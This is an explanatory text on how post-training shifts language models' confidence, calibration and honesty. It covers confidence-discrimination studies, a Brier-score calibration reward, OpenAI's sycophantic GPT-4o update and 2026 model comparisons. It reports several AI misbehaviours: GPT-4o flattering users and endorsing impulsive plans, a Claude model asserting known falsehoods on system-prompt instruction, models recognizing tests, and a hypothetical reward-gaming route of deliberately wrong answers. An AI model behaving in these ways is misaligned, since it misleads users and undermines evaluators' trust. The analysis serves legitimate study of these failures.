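Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started three training runs from the same model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with the same mixture of mathematics problems:

- Supervised fine-tuning used solutions written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer.
- In on-policy distillation, the smaller model wrote its own solutions, and the larger one supplied the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training moved the smaller model's probabilities toward these.
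- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for a correct final answer.

The starting model had already been post-trained, so the results show the effect of one further stage. The reinforcement learning run was also the only one without a larger model as teacher, so the runs differ in more than their training objective.

The researchers measured confidence at each token as the average of −log p over the 20 most probable next tokens. The average is high when one token dominates, because the others have tiny probabilities. With only three tokens, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 3.1, while 40%, 30% and 30% give 1.1. This average isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy to calculate an ECE. The researchers measured discrimination, although they call their subject calibration.

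Three tests check whether the model's confidence is useful at different stages. The first checks whether the model's confidence in the first token, before it writes anything, separates problems it will solve from ones it won't. A problem counts as solved if the most common of the model's sampled answers is right. The second checks whether stopping solutions when their confidence drops during reasoning saves tokens without losing accuracy. The third checks whether voting among only the most confident tenth of the finished solutions beats voting among all of them. The table gives averages over four sets of competition and school mathematics problems.

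| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it then got wrong than on those it solved. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the AUROC was 0.255, far outside what chance would produce. The AUROCs on AIME 2024 (0.464) and AIME 2025 (0.382) could be due to chance, because each set has only 30 problems.

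Li and colleagues conclude that this model is poor at judging difficulty in advance, since the reward depends only on the final answer and doesn't directly guide the early tokens. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but a value of 0.255 means that the first token is informative in the opposite direction. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. Perhaps the model begins its answers to hard problems with a stock phrase and its answers to easy ones in more varied ways, though the study didn't test this.

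Once the model trained by reinforcement learning had committed to an approach, it became more confident in its correct solutions than in its incorrect ones. Voting among the tenth of solutions in which it was most confident raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 0.2 for the starting model. A tester would therefore conclude that reinforcement learning had ruined the model's discrimination if they looked only at the first token, but had improved it if they looked at whole solutions.

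On-policy distillation had nearly the opposite effect. Confidence was informative early in the reasoning, but later it became higher for incorrect solutions than for correct ones. Li and colleagues found that restricting the confidence score to the first 60% of each solution helped, but voting by confidence still did worse than an ordinary vote (55.0% against 58.5%). Part of that shortfall may come from having fewer votes, since the filter leaves about 26 of 256 solutions, and a vote among 26 chosen at random would probably also be less accurate than a vote among all of them.

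The model trained on written solutions was more confident in correct solutions than in incorrect ones through most of the reasoning, which made it the best suited to early stopping. Stopping its low-confidence solutions early cut token use to 30% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. The same cut raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy only from 21.6% to 22.9%, although it had reached 25.1% with half the tokens. Stopping that model very early discards solutions before its confidence is a good indicator of whether they are correct.

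### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If a reward for right answers encourages overconfidence, adding a penalty for wrong confidence should discourage it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by having the model reason, answer, and then state a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

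p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An ordinary reward of c averages p whatever confidence the model states.

Some proper scores, such as the logarithmic score, would not work as the penalty. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model could therefore gain by deliberately answering hard questions wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

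The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model once with the ordinary reward and once with the new one, which they call RLCR. They used HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
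|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLCR model is better than its base on every measure, so it has drifted for the better. The improvement carried over to questions unlike those in training, although an ECE of 0.21 is still high.

The ordinary reward also lowered ECE on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often. If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which gives 0.93 for the base model and 1.00 after training. The trained model stated almost complete certainty every time, and this made ECE worse on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

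These are percentages that the model states in words, which a base model has had little practice doing. Hu and colleagues used answer probabilities instead and measured an ECE of 0.06 for the same base model on MMLU-Pro. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that much of the base model's ECE of 0.53 reflects how the researchers asked for its confidence. RLCR may therefore have taught the model to express information it already had. Results from the model trained with the ordinary reward support this. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of the RLCR model's stated confidence.

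RLCR changes the reward and also adds a prompt instruction to analyze uncertainty before stating a numerical confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the effects of these changes separately. Giving the analysis prompt to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

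In a second experiment, on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.39 in the base model to 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy rose from 56% to about 73% with either method. One version of RLCR began with a short round of fine-tuning on 500 examples, with analyses of uncertainty written by another model. This version had the best calibration on unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 0.18 against 0.45 for the base model, but its accuracy on them was only 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the base model and 50.9% for RLCR without the fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

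*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. Neither method directly addresses truthfulness under social pressure, which depends on other parts of the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback.

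OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

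A small change in the weights of a reward can reverse the direction of training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whichever reply scores higher. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on user ratings. With weights of 80% on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, the frank reply scores 0.06 higher overall. With weights of 65% and 35%, the flattering reply scores 0.045 higher.

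OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Tests of mathematics or coding usually don't include a user who hopes for a particular answer, so they can miss sycophancy. People who enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly, so the user trial measured much the same preference that the new reward had strengthened and was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead with the release.

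OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to that process. It said that problems such as hallucination and deception could now block a launch, whereas before it had mostly tracked them without delaying releases. It also planned to offer some users an optional early trial, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and describe known limitations in release notes. These changes should make a similar failure easier to catch. But OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or whether the restored version was more sycophantic than GPT-4o's base model.

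The drift is hard to attribute mainly because the changes interacted. Testing each change separately would not have revealed a problem that appeared only when OpenAI combined them. A developer would also need to test the combined model, then remove the changes one by one to see which removal helps.

### Comparisons between releases in 2026

Developers now publish more about honesty, but they often compare a new model with an earlier release. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination and sycophancy. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares how the model and GPT-5.6 Sol handle harmful requests, which concerns disposition more than truthfulness. Neither comparison shows how far a release has moved from its base model.

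Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section. OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider the evidence that the model can recognize tests.

A newer release can be less honest than its predecessors in some respects. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert something it knows to be false, when it judges that the falsehood would do little harm.

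Mythos 5.1 also declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. That could happen without any change in the model's knowledge or calibration. Suppose an older model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while a newer one answers 88 and gets 58 right. Of the 18 extra answers, eight are right, or 44%. If both models would have had about 44% confidence in those answers, they are equally well calibrated there, and the newer one is just more willing to guess. If the newer model has 80% confidence in them, it has become overconfident. Telling these cases apart requires each model's confidence on all 100 questions, including the ones it declines to answer.
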